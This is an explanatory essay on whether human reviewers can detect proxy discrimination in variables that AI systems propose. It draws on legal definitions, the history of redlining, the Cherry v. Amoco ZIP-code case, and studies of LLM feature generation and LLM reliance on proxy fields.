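# Can human reviewers catch proxy discrimination in variables proposed by AI?

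## What a proxy variable is and what catching one means

A predictive model uses recorded facts to estimate something that can't be observed yet, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Each of these facts is a variable, also called a feature in machine-learning papers. Anti-discrimination law forbids or limits different treatment based on certain characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability, which are called protected attributes. A proxy is a variable that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it. Analysts used to choose a model's variables themselves. AI systems can now propose them, and human reviewers have to notice any that are proxies for attributes such as race or sex. How often reviewers succeed is an empirical question, but the answer depends on which variables count as proxies, and lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about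 that.

In *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides, law professor Prince describes a car insurance model that predicts claims from whether a driver shops at a men's clothing store. Shopping there doesn't affect the chance of a crash, but it helps predict claims because the driver is probably a man, and men and women claim at different rates. Deleting the gender column from the insurer's data leaves this link intact. Computer scientists call such a deletion fairness through unawareness, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes it as ineffective because other variables still encode the attribute. A first name on a résumé can reveal gender by itself. A browsing history can be a combined proxy, revealing gender through many page visits that would each look innocent.

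### Two legal theories and one ratio

US law has two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, directly or through a deliberate stand-in. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, and a plaintiff does not have to prove intent. The law firm Ogletree Deakins cautions that adverse-impact analysis, the statistical work that lawyers commission in such cases, measures outcomes and is not a third theory.

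The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides the acceptance rate of the disadvantaged group by that of the advantaged group. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* gives the hypothetical example of a hiring model that recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The ratio is 20% divided by 80%, or 0.25.

Acceptance rates: 400 / 500 = 0.80 and 100 / 500 = 0.20

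Adverse impact ratio: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. The threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines on employee selection, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is moving to rescind, according to the National Law Review. An employer with a low ratio can argue that the practice serves a business necessity, but can still lose if a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need.

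European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. A company that screens job applicants by postal code to keep out an ethnic group is hiding deliberate discrimination. But accidental discrimination by proxy is probably more common, according to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025). It usually counts as indirect discrimination, and the people it harms may never find out.

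The ratio describes a model's output as a whole. A hiring model with a ratio of 0.25 might use one proxy variable or twenty. It might also use none, because the groups may differ in something the job requires.

### Prince and Schwarcz's definition

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that meets two conditions. The practice disproportionately harms members of a protected group, and its usefulness to the firm derives "at least in part" from that effect, because the practice sorts people by the protected attribute.

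Their main example is a life insurer whose model sets higher premiums for members of a certain Facebook group. The group works to give African Americans more access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Its members are more likely than other people to have a family connection to those cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. So the insurer is using membership as a proxy for genetic information. In econometric terms, membership would probably stop predicting claims in a model that also included each applicant's genetic predisposition.

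The surcharge plausibly falls hardest on Black applicants. But if factors such as income and access to health care explain racial differences in life expectancy, membership would predict claims equally well in a model that included race. The racial harm, which Prince and Schwarcz call fortuitous, is therefore disparate impact but not proxy discrimination.

A firm can meet both conditions without meaning to. Redlining, the refusal of banks and insurers to serve mainly Black neighborhoods, was disparate treatment because firms intentionally chose location for its link to race. But an insurer that sets its software to minimize claims may never learn why membership in a Facebook group helps predict them. Prince and Schwarcz treat such unintentional cases as a subset of disparate impact, a theory that federal employment and housing law recognizes and state insurance law mostly does not.

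They also sort proxy discrimination by the reason the protected attribute predicts the outcome.

- **Causal:** the attribute itself brings the outcome about. People whose HTT gene has more than a threshold number of repeats essentially always develop Huntington's disease. A model without the genetic test can recover some of the same information from visits to a Huntington's support website.
- **Opaque:** the attribute predicts the outcome through something that nobody can yet measure well. Sex predicts car-insurance claims partly because girls tend to drive more safely than boys when young, and care behind the wheel is hard to quantify. If insurers get good data on sudden stops, they will have a more direct measure and less use for a stand-in for sex.
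- **Indirect:** the attribute stands in for something measurable that the data happen to lack. Suppose a job suits tall people and the employer has no record of height. Sex correlates with height, and Netflix viewing correlates with sex, so a model may end up scoring applicants by what they watch. Once the employer adds height to the data, the viewing record loses its value.

Real variables mix causal, opaque and indirect proxy discrimination. Women live longer than men partly for biological reasons, partly because of measurable habits such as smoking, and probably also for social reasons that nobody can readily measure, so a proxy for sex in a life-insurance model would involve all three types. Prince and Schwarcz concede that identifying proxy discrimination, though fairly easy in theory, is "immensely difficult" in practice.

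They also regard unintentional proxy discrimination by AI as virtually inevitable when the law bars a trait that predicts the outcome and no permitted data capture its predictive power more directly. Removing the obvious proxies only shifts the model to less intuitive ones. Without genetic tests or family history, for example, it can draw on television habits, spending or location. They base this argument on how training works, and how strongly it applies in a given case depends on how much the remaining data reveal. If the argument holds, a reviewer could remove every proxy that people would recognize and still leave others in place.

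### Rival definitions

Other writers define "proxy" more loosely or more strictly. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) divides the existing definitions into recurring elements. The most central is capacity, meaning how accurately a variable can recreate the protected attribute. Some writers require only capacity, so they count anything correlated with race as a proxy for race. Others also require that the model use the variable, or that its decisions be associated with the attribute. Tschantz reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring that the model use the variable because of its capacity.

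Defining a proxy by correlation alone gives some odd results. In a model that predicts sickle cell anemia, a genetic test for the sickle hemoglobin variant would count as a proxy for race because it correlates with race, even though it bears on the disease far more directly than race does. Datta and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the variable and the attribute to predict each other, but it has its own problem. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, the room a person uses is a proxy for sex. The individual locker is not, even though it completely identifies the person's sex, because knowing someone's sex isn't enough to tell which locker they have. Datta and colleagues reply that the locker can yield a proxy, since anyone can work out the room from it.

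The strength of a correlation also depends on where it is measured. Tschantz imagines a variable that has no correlation with the attribute worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. If a hiring tool is sold everywhere but used mostly in Atlanta, it is unclear which correlation should count. Since almost any two interesting variables correlate at least weakly, an auditor can go "proxy fishing" and label most of the proposed variables proxies. Tschantz treats proxy discrimination as a cluster of concerns that apply by degrees, and doubts that the term alone can separate permitted variables from forbidden ones.

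The US Federal Reserve's definition is among the narrowest. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), it counts a variable as a proxy when the variable predicts the outcome only through its association with the group. The paper objects that whether a variable counts as a proxy then depends on the particular prediction task, and that nobody can apply the definition without data on outcomes. Suppose that adding race to a model cuts the weight on some variable by a third. Part of that variable's usefulness came from race, so it meets Prince and Schwarcz's second condition ("at least in part") but not the Federal Reserve's definition ("only").

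In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the law professor Hellman (2025) attributes the stricter wording to Prince and Schwarcz. Her complaint that their account would miss ZIP codes depends on that reading, but her larger argument does not. She sorts the existing accounts into statistical, historical and intentional ones. On a historical account, a variable is a proxy if past discrimination explains its connection to the group. On the intentional account, which she finds in US constitutional law, a variable is a proxy only if somebody chose it in order to select by the attribute. By that standard, machine learning contains almost no proxies. The Supreme Court applied the standard in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), which concerned a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court declined to treat the preference as sex discrimination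 because the legislature had not adopted it for its effect on women.

Hellman thinks that all three accounts match ways people really use the word "proxy", and that we can't choose between them by looking at the word alone. People want to know whether a decision that relies on the variable should face the same burden of justification as one that relies on the attribute. Using a proxy in this sense can still be justified, since even open use of a protected attribute sometimes is. To apply the idea, one has to decide whether discrimination is acting for a certain reason or from a certain cause, and why the law protects some attributes and not others.

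She answers that causes are enough, and that the law protects race and sex because decisions based on them are especially likely to demean people. Her test is therefore whether using the variable expresses much the same thing as using the attribute. Downgrading graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, meets this test, but preferring first-generation college students does not, even if a university does so to admit more Black and Latino applicants. The test is weak here because a purchase pattern with no public meaning seems to express nothing, however closely it tracks race.

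The Facebook group shows how far these accounts diverge on a single variable.

| Account | Proxy for genetic predisposition? | Proxy for race? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Yes | Yes |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Yes | Probably not |
| Historical | Probably not | Arguable |
| Intentional | Only if the insurer chose it for that purpose | Only if the insurer chose it for that purpose |
| Hellman's expressive test | Unclear | Arguably yes |

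The last row is an extrapolation, because Hellman does not apply her test to this case. But a group that exists to help African Americans has a public connection to race, much as Wellesley has to women, so by her reasoning it could be a proxy, although Prince and Schwarcz see a coincidence. The historical verdict on race is also open, and depends on whether past discrimination explains why Black patients needed such a group.

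### Gameable signals

Reviewers may also have to look for gameable signals, which are variables that people can change to improve their score without changing what the score should measure. An applicant who learns about the life insurer's model can leave the Facebook group and get a lower premium without changing their risk of cancer. That variable is both a proxy and gameable, but a variable can have either fault without the other. The number of repeats in a gene can't be gamed, because nobody can alter it. A lender that rewarded borrowers for keeping their phones charged might learn little about anyone's race or sex, but any borrower with a charger could game the variable.

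A change in behavior that improves a score is not gaming if it improves the score by lowering the risk. For example, drivers whose insurer counts sudden stops may drive more carefully and so brake less sharply.

Reviewers also need different evidence to catch the two faults. A proxy can be detected in existing data, at least where those data record the protected attribute. A gameable signal can seem to be an excellent predictor in past data because people didn't know it would be used to assess them, so the reviewer has to predict what applicants will do once they find out.

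### Three jobs that all go by the name of review

Some reviewers get only a list of proposed variables, perhaps with a line of description each, and judge them from general knowledge. A variable that refers to a men's clothing store is easy to spot as a proxy for sex. But Prince and Schwarcz point out that an insurer may know exactly which variable raises a price and still not see that it works by capturing genetic risk. Reviewers can use a list of names to guess at correlations or judge what a variable expresses, but not to determine where its predictive power comes from.

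Other reviewers look at a model's outputs, often alongside an explanation that shows how much each variable pushed the model toward its output. Someone who handles one applicant at a time will not see a ratio of 0.25, which appears only across many decisions. Explanations can also mislead. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses a more formal kind, a set of conditions that account for a decision, and shows that such a set can omit the protected attribute and still fit only people who share it. In its credit example, a man called Yahya gets a good rating based on conditions that don't include gender but hold only for men. To notice this, a reviewer needs background knowledge that the explanation does not supply.

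The remaining job is to test statistically how a variable, or the model's output, relates to the protected attribute. Swisher proposes measuring how much information a model's output carries about race. In his hiring example it carries 0.278 bits, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means that the output reveals race completely. Such a result can count against a model without showing which variable is responsible. The test also requires data on the protected attribute, which is one reason Prince and Schwarcz want the law to allow, and perhaps require, firms to collect it.

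### Hits and false alarms

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of real proxies they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless variables they flag. Neither rate means much without the other, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate but also flags every harmless variable.

Suppose an AI system proposes 200 variables, of which 10 are proxies and 190 are harmless. A reviewer with a 60% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate catches 6 proxies, misses 4, and wrongly flags 19 harmless variables. About a quarter of the 25 flags are right. The share is low because harmless variables far outnumber proxies. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 2% would leave about 4 wrong flags, so about 6 in 10 flags would be right. Raising the hit rate to 100% at the original false-alarm rate would help much less, with 10 of 29 flags right.

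These figures assume that somebody knows which 10 variables are the proxies. If any variable that correlates noticeably with race counted as a proxy, 60 of the 200 might qualify, including 20 of the 25 the reviewer flagged. With the same flags, the reviewer's hit rate would fall from 60% to 33%, the false-alarm rate would fall from 10% to under 4%, and four in five flags would be correct.

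## ZIP codes in lending, from redlining maps to credit scores

The ZIP code is the standard example of a proxy for race in American lending because where people live is linked to their race. That link is older than ZIP codes. In the 1930s, lenders and federal officials did not need a proxy because they openly considered race when they assessed neighborhoods.

### Race on the form

In 1933, when about 40% of home borrowers were behind on their mortgages, the federal government created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC). By June 1936, it had bought more than a million troubled loans from lenders and refinanced them on easier terms. Its officials then had these loans to manage, and between 1935 and 1940 they drew maps of 239 cities that graded neighborhoods by lending risk. Green (A) was the safest grade, followed by blue (B), yellow (C) and red (D).

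Local real estate professionals made most of the judgments behind the maps. Most cities had 4 to 12 consultants, according to *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023). In Cleveland, 19 realtors helped inspect and describe 189 areas, and a smaller group that included the city planning commissioner then reviewed the whole map. The form for each area had entries for house prices, rents, state of repair, and the residents' usual occupations and incomes. It also had entries for the area's racial makeup and "infiltration" by Black or foreign families.

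Race sometimes determined a neighborhood's grade. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) cites a red area in Tacoma, Washington, that, according to its description, might have been graded "low yellow" but for its Black and "low class Foreign" residents.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), created in 1934, insured private lenders' mortgages and rated neighborhoods. Its 1934 manual listed "the ingress of undesirable racial or nationality groups" among the more important threats to a neighborhood. The FHA rated a mortgage higher if something protected the area against such changes, and it could lower the rating or refuse insurance if they might happen during the life of the loan. By 1949 it was insuring the mortgages on a third of newly built homes.

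Both systems explicitly used race as an input, but their output was a letter assigned to a place. Anyone who used only the letter would have been using race without having to look at it.

### Did the maps cause the damage or record it?

In 1930 Black people made up 14.6% of residents in the areas that HOLC later graded D and 1.5% in those it graded C. By 1980 the shares were 46.2% and 30.7%. Economic historians disagree about how much the maps affected these neighborhoods.

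Aaronson and colleagues think the HOLC maps did harm. They studied quarter-mile strips on either side of the boundaries between grades in 149 cities. Neighborhoods on opposite sides often differed before HOLC drew the maps, so the researchers compared these boundaries with others, weighted to match them on earlier racial and housing patterns. They attribute to the maps 15 to 30% of the later gaps between D and C areas in home ownership and in the Black share of residents, and 40% of the gap in house values. They also attribute to the maps about half of the gaps in home ownership and house values between C and B areas, even though almost no Black people lived in either before the maps.

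Fishback, LaVoice and their co-authors read the maps mainly as a record of disadvantage that already existed. In their nine large northern cities, over 97% of Black residents lived in areas that HOLC would color red, but 82% of the people in those areas were white. As early as 1930, house prices were 9% lower on the D side of a future boundary than on the C side. Red areas with many Black residents were also poorer than red areas with few, the reverse of what one would expect if graders had marked down Black neighborhoods for race alone. They estimate that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in red areas. They don't dispute that many of the graders were racist, and they attribute the disadvantage itself to discrimination in jobs, schools and housing.

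Much of the disagreement is about the comparison boundaries. If local brokers could foresee decline that the census did not record, decline that was going to happen anyway would be wrongly attributed to the maps. Aaronson and colleagues avoid this problem with a second test, which uses the fact that HOLC mapped only cities of at least 40,000 people. Cities just above that cutoff later did worse on home ownership, house values and rents than cities just below it.

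The other key question is whether lenders ever saw the maps. HOLC had made about 90% of its loans before the mapping began. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, traced more than 16,000 loans in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. Black borrowers received about 10% of HOLC's loans in Baltimore, where 4% of homeowners were Black. By contrast, the researchers found one FHA-insured loan to a Black borrower in Greensboro, which had about 1,300 Black homeowners by 1940, and none in Peoria. The FHA avoided the same neighborhoods before and after HOLC mapped them, so it evidently did not need the maps.

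Aaronson and colleagues answer that official secrecy doesn't prove that nobody saw the maps, and they quote a Chicago real estate official who hoped to "borrow" one. They accept that where the two agencies' boundaries coincided, their estimates combine the effects of both. In Chicago, the only city where they could compare the two maps, about 82% of the population lived in areas with the same grade on each. The boundary results may therefore largely measure redlining by the FHA. The city-size result is harder to explain that way, since the FHA presumably worked in cities both above and below the size cutoff, but that result covers only smaller cities.

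The dispute changes little for someone reviewing a credit model today. On either account, past discrimination explains much of why an address predicts race, and that is enough to meet the historical definition of a proxy in Hellman's scheme.

### Race banned, location still available

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibited racial discrimination in housing, including home loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 also applied to other credit, but at first it prohibited discrimination based only on sex and marital status. Congress added race, color, religion, national origin and age in the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, but not place of residence. Outside home lending, the rules also stopped creditors from asking about an applicant's race, so a lender could still use addresses but had no direct way to check whether they screened out applicants of a particular race.

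Companies used location in several ways. A credit bureau owned by Hooper Holmes sold reports on addresses instead of people, and the Federal Trade Commission (1980) alleged that some applicants lost credit because of neighbors, relatives or former residents. The retailer Montgomery Ward agreed in 1979 to stop using ZIP codes to evaluate applications, according to the Department of Justice's *The Attorney General's Report to Congress* (1980). The complaint accused Ward of giving rejected applicants misleading reasons, including some that its evaluation had never considered, rather than of using ZIP codes. Lenders could also use location before anyone applied. In a case that ended in a 1994 decree, the Department of Justice accused Chevy Chase Bank, near Washington, D.C., of refusing to market its loans in minority neighborhoods.

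### Cherry v. Amoco Oil

In 1978 a white woman named Cherry, who lived in a mostly Black part of Atlanta, sued Amoco Oil after it refused her a gasoline credit card. Amoco's letter gave three reasons: her income level, her type of bank references, and "our credit experience in your immediate geographical area." Amoco determined the area by ZIP code. Cherry argued that in a city with segregated housing this amounted to racial discrimination.

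Amoco replied that a white applicant had no standing to complain of discrimination against Black people. Judge Evans (1979) disagreed in *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co*, because the Act protects "any applicant." Cherry could therefore sue if a discriminatory variable had led Amoco to deny her the card. The Department of Justice had filed a brief supporting her.

The case went to trial in April 1980. A computer scored every application on 38 variables and granted or refused credit based on the total. According to Judge Evans's opinion in *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (1980), Amoco rated each ZIP code from 1 to 5 and gave low ratings where it had had trouble with late payment. A rating of 1 or 2 counted against the applicant, and a 3 had no effect. Cherry's ZIP code, 30310, had a 1. Nobody disputed that she would have got the card if her ZIP code had been rated 3 or higher and the rest of her application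 had stayed the same. In the part of Atlanta at issue, Amoco had given low ratings to every predominantly non-white ZIP code and to many predominantly white ones.

Cherry's expert, a sociologist, used the 1970 census to estimate the non-white share of each ZIP code rated 1 or 2, then plotted that share against Amoco's acceptance rate. Acceptance fell as the non-white share rose.

Evans agreed with Cherry that a plaintiff could rely on disparate impact under the Act, partly because she thought discrimination in credit was more likely to be unintentional than deliberate. But she found the plot inadequate. It showed the effect of all 38 variables together, so income or occupation might have produced the pattern. It also used the race of residents, and the people who applied for Amoco cards might not have resembled their neighbors. Cherry could hardly have used the applicants' own race, because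 the law kept Amoco from recording it.

The plot also included only ZIP codes that already carried a penalty, so it could not show the penalty's effect, apart from any difference between a 1 and a 2.

Evans then looked at the evidence herself. She wrote that the ZIP code might be "a mere substitute for consideration of the applicant's race" if nearly all Black residents lived in low-rated areas and nearly all white residents lived elsewhere. She saw no such pattern, since most of the low-rated ZIP codes were predominantly white and their combined population was 60% white and 40% Black.

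Those percentages describe who lived in the penalized areas. To see whom the penalty hit hardest, one needs the share of each group that lived there. Evans accepted that close to 70% of Black people in the Atlanta region lived in the low-rated, predominantly non-white ZIP codes. Suppose, for illustration, that the region was a quarter Black and three-quarters white, and that 70% was the share for all low-rated areas. Then for every 1,000 residents:

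Black residents in low-rated areas: 70% of 250 = 175

White residents in low-rated areas: 175 × 60/40 = about 262, or 35% of 750

Black residents would have been twice as likely as white residents to face the penalty. Since 30% of Black residents and 65% of white residents would have avoided it, the adverse impact ratio is 0.46. That is well below the 0.8 threshold, but the ratio is based on residents rather than applicants and covers only one of 38 variables.

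Evans suggested a comparison of this kind, which would take people with incomes typical of Amoco's applicants and check whether the ratings penalized a much larger share of the Black group than of the white group. If they did, Amoco would have to show that ZIP codes made its predictions more accurate. But she didn't have the data, and she noted that some well-off white areas, such as Buckhead, also had low ratings. In June 1980 she ruled for Amoco.

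In early May, The Christian Science Monitor's *For the Record (2)* had already reported that Amoco would stop using ZIP codes and pay a $200,000 civil penalty, and that 30,000 to 50,000 rejected people might become eligible for accounts. The Federal Trade Commission had charged that using ZIP codes in effect discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants. Its complaint also covered women, so the 30,000 to 50,000 rejections can't all be attributed to ZIP codes. Because Amoco settled, no court tested the charges.

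### What made the ZIP code easy to recognize

Cherry connected the letter that the law required Amoco to send her with where she lived, although she was not a reviewer and had never seen the scoring system. Someone reviewing a newly proposed variable would lack most of what let her make that connection.

Anyone who knows about redlining will suspect that a ZIP code is a proxy for race before seeing any data. With a new variable, reviewers have no such history of maps and lawsuits to draw on, unless the variable refers to something with its own public history, such as a women's college.

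A variable's name may not help reviewers much either. "ZIP code" is easy to understand, but Amoco scored its own record of late payment in each ZIP code. A reviewer who saw only "previous credit experience" might have taken it for the applicant's payment history. A variable with a clear name can also have a fault that the name doesn't reveal. Income was one of the 38 variables, and the Commission alleged that Amoco discriminated against women by failing to treat alimony, child support and part-time pay like other income.

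Because the census publishes the racial makeup of places, the sociologist could estimate the racial makeup of a neighborhood without asking anyone at Amoco, though the evidence still fell short. No census reports the race of people who go nine days between grocery trips. If a lender scored that interval, a rejected applicant might get a letter that said so, but would have no published table showing the race of other people with the same interval.

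## AI systems that propose variables

Until recently, a person had to think of a variable, such as the number of days between a customer's grocery trips, before a lender could use it to score customers. A language model can now write dozens of such variables from little more than a list of column names, and an algorithm that reads images can find a predictive pattern that nobody has a word for. People still take part in both processes, but the designers don't usually ask them whether a variable is a proxy.

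### From column names to code

*Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes variables in rounds. The model receives the prediction task, the name and type of every column in the data, and a record of how earlier variables performed. It returns new variables, each with a name, a line of Python that computes it from existing columns, and an explanation of why it should help. In the main experiments, GPT-4o wrote 15 candidates a round for up to 50 rounds. The prompt includes instructions not to use the outcome itself, to avoid ideas like those that failed and to build on those that worked. It doesn't mention protected attributes. *PromptFE* (Zou, Utke and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop, in which a language model builds variables, explains them and learns from their results.

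One variable that Li and colleagues' system selected has the name "lifestyle risk balance enhanced". It adds up three yes-or-no answers, about eating fruit, eating vegetables and exercising. It then divides the total by one plus the answers about smoking, heavy drinking and going without a doctor because of the cost. Take someone who eats well, exercises, and neither smokes nor drinks heavily:

Could afford a doctor: (1 + 1 + 1) / (0 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 3

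Could not afford a doctor: (1 + 1 + 1) / (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 1.5

Being unable to pay for a doctor halves this person's "lifestyle" score. The variable may be a proxy for a protected attribute, depending on the data, but a reviewer who saw only its name would have no reason to check. Reading the code would reveal the problem, at least in a formula this short. Another selected variable, "multi axis risk composite", combines eleven columns, including age.

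A formula can combine information about race from several columns into a single variable with a harmless-sounding name. A reviewer would then be looking at a combined proxy, although the formula adds no information about race that wasn't already in the columns.

### When the system asks a person

To test a candidate properly, the system has to refit the prediction model with the new variable added. This takes time, so the system first estimates which candidate is worth testing. A separate neural network, trained on the results so far, predicts how much each candidate would improve the model and how uncertain that prediction is. The system then ranks candidates by an optimistic score, which favors ideas it knows little about:

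Optimistic score = expected gain + k × uncertainty

The multiplier k grows with the number of candidates and rounds, and is about 3.5 for 15 candidates in the first round. The system tests the highest-scoring candidate and keeps it only if adding it improves the model's predictions on validation data (records held back from training).

Before the test, the system may show a person the top candidate and the runner-up, but only if two conditions are met. First, the runner-up's optimistic score must exceed the top candidate's pessimistic score, which subtracts the uncertainty term instead of adding it. Otherwise the top candidate is clearly better and the person doesn't need to be asked. Second, the sum of the two uncertainties, multiplied by k, must be at least 4, a threshold that represents the demand on the person's time.

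Suppose candidate A has an expected gain of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1.0, while candidate B has an expected gain of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2.

A's optimistic score: 0.5 + 3.5 × 1.0 = 4.0

A's pessimistic score: 0.5 − 3.5 × 1.0 = −3.0

B's optimistic score: 1.0 + 3.5 × 0.2 = 1.7

Combined uncertainty: 3.5 × (1.0 + 0.2) = 4.2

Both conditions hold, so the system asks the person which candidate looks more promising. If A's uncertainty were 0.5, the combined figure would be about 2.5 and the system would choose without asking. The system uses the person's answer to update its estimates, then tests whichever candidate scores higher, which may not be the one the person picked.

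This rule makes sense for finding useful variables, but it would work badly as a check for proxies. If the system can estimate the benefits of two candidate variables with confidence, no person sees them, even if both are obvious stand-ins for race. A person who does see a pair has to prefer one and can't reject both.

Li and colleagues tested the rule on 31 machine-learning engineers, researchers and graduate students. Participants predicted airline passengers' satisfaction over 40 rounds, after seeing which of the original columns mattered most. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three ways of working with GPT-4o. In the control group, people thought of the variables and GPT-4o turned their instructions into code. In the other two groups, GPT-4o proposed the variables. It chose when to ask for a preference in one group, and the rule determined this in the other.

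People working under the rule produced better-performing models than the control group (p = 0.011), but the researchers report no significant advantage over the group in which GPT-4o chose when to ask. People under the rule also finished faster than the control group (p < 0.001) and the group in which GPT-4o chose (p = 0.02), and they reported less mental effort than either. With about ten people per group, the study could detect only large differences.

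The same paper gives larger benchmark results labeled "with human", but GPT-4o played the human in those. The evidence about real people therefore comes from the 31 participants. The researchers asked them which candidate was more useful but not whether a candidate was a proxy, and the data, a survey of airline passengers, gave them little reason to consider it. The study therefore can't provide a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for detecting proxies. The researchers also counted time saved as a success, though checking for proxies would probably take more time.

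### Why selection by accuracy can favor proxies

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 loan applicants, half from each of two groups. For reasons missing from the lender's data, 10% of one group and 30% of the other default. A language model proposes a shopping habit as a variable. Four in five people with the habit belong to the group that defaults more, and four in five without it belong to the other group. Within each group, people with and without the habit default at the same rate.

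Default rate with the habit: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

Default rate without the habit: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

The habit separates people with a 26% risk from people with a 14% risk, so it improves predictions on the validation data and the system keeps the variable. But it predicts risk only through group membership, so it would count as a proxy even under the Federal Reserve's narrow definition. The validation score can't reveal this because it only compares predictions with outcomes.

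Many proxies would fail the same test because other columns already contain the same information. But with the settings above, the system can write 750 candidates and test 50 of them, so it has many chances to find a proxy that adds information the other columns lack.

*Memory-Augmented LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Automated Feature Generation on Tabular Data* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes MALMAS, a system of six language-model agents that specialize in different sorts of variable, such as combinations of columns or averages within groups. In each round the system scores the new variables on validation data, keeps the top three, and adds a record of what worked to later prompts. Dong and colleagues warn that this score "may inadvertently favor transformations that correlate with sensitive attributes" if the data contain such attributes or proxies for them. The memory could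 make this worse, because later prompts would encourage variables similar to any proxy that scored well.

The MALMAS paper recommends marking protected attributes in advance and auditing for fairness. Marking would catch a column labeled "sex" but not a shopping habit that acts as a proxy for it. For its experiments, the paper reports only predictive performance, even on two datasets that fairness researchers often use, one of census incomes and one of German credit applicants. On the German data, MALMAS raised the AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.756 to 0.775, but that figure doesn't show whether proxies contributed to the gain. Generating variables took an average of 27 minutes and $0.17 per dataset, so a lender could easily produce more of them than its reviewers could examine.

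### Can language models flag the proxies themselves?

Language models have learned a lot about how men's and women's lives differ, so they might recognize proxies that a validation score doesn't reveal. GPT-5 did so in an experiment in *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had it build decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. One task was to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. They told GPT-5 to make the tree as gender-neutral as possible, even if it performed worse.

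In the published excerpts of its reasoning, GPT-5 wrote that the tree relied heavily on marital status, which it linked to gender. It wrote that it would remove that column and "relationship", whose values include husband and wife. Later it wrote that it might also drop occupation as "a potential proxy" and weekly working hours as "known to differ by sex". The resulting tree treated men and women more equally than one built without the instruction, but was somewhat less accurate.

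Results on a second dataset, about school performance, depended heavily on the instruction. The researchers again asked for gender neutrality but did not tell GPT-5 that parental education was also protected. They measured how far any group's rate of positive predictions differed from the average, with 0 meaning no difference. For gender, this fell from 0.10 to 0.07, but the worse of the results for gender and parental education rose from 0.10 to 0.20. To find the gender columns, GPT-5 searched for any three columns that together behaved like one three-way category. It planned to delete every such set, accepting that this would also remove family income.

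GPT-5 may not check for proxies unless asked. In a task about gym class attendance with no fairness instruction, it proposed a variable marking members who weigh 85 kilograms or more. More men than women weigh that much, but the published excerpt doesn't mention sex. The published excerpts were selected from a few runs, so they show that a model can name some proxies on request but don't give a hit rate or false-alarm rate.

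Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, instead measured how heavily language models rely on proxies when they judge people. They simulated patients and asked four models which of two patients should have priority. In the main setup, each patient had twelve numeric fields, eight of which affected the patient's true risk. The other four were proxies, whose values shifted with membership of a group that the prompt never mentioned.

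To measure how much a model relied on the proxies, Wu and Xiao replaced one patient's four proxy values with those the patient would have had as a member of the other group. They kept everything else the same and recorded how much the model's probability of choosing that patient changed. For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian linear regression, an ordinary statistical model, to the same 80 labeled examples that the language models saw.

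In one condition, the proxies carried no information about risk. The regression's average reliance on them was zero, but the language models' choices moved by 21 to 29 percentage points, partly because of how the values were labeled. Wu and Xiao sorted each proxy into four bands and labeled the bands either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Every model relied more on the proxies when the bands were numbered, although for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance.

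| Model | Original numbers | Levels 1 to 4 | Arbitrary codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Regression | 0 | −5.1 | −5.1 |

*Reliance on uninformative proxies, in percentage points.*

The language models also failed to adjust their reliance on the proxies as Wu and Xiao made the proxies more predictive. The regression's reliance rose from 0 to 23 points, while the language models' hardly changed. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the proxies were worthless and 21 points when about 23 would have been right. An auditor who measured only the size of the effect would have seen almost no difference between the two cases.

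Without examples in the prompt, reliance fell by 7 to 21 points when the same numbers had names that referred to neighborhoods and occupations instead of biomarkers. This hints that models treat suspicious names with caution, but Wu and Xiao point out that a higher "community health index" naturally suggests less need for care, so the models may just have been following the meaning of the name. With 80 examples in the prompt, the gap between the two sets of names nearly disappeared for Claude and GPT.

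In another test, using real hospital records, Wu and Xiao changed a patient's insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. They designed the task so that this change justified a shift of 10.4 points in Claude's choices, but the choices shifted by 40.3 points.

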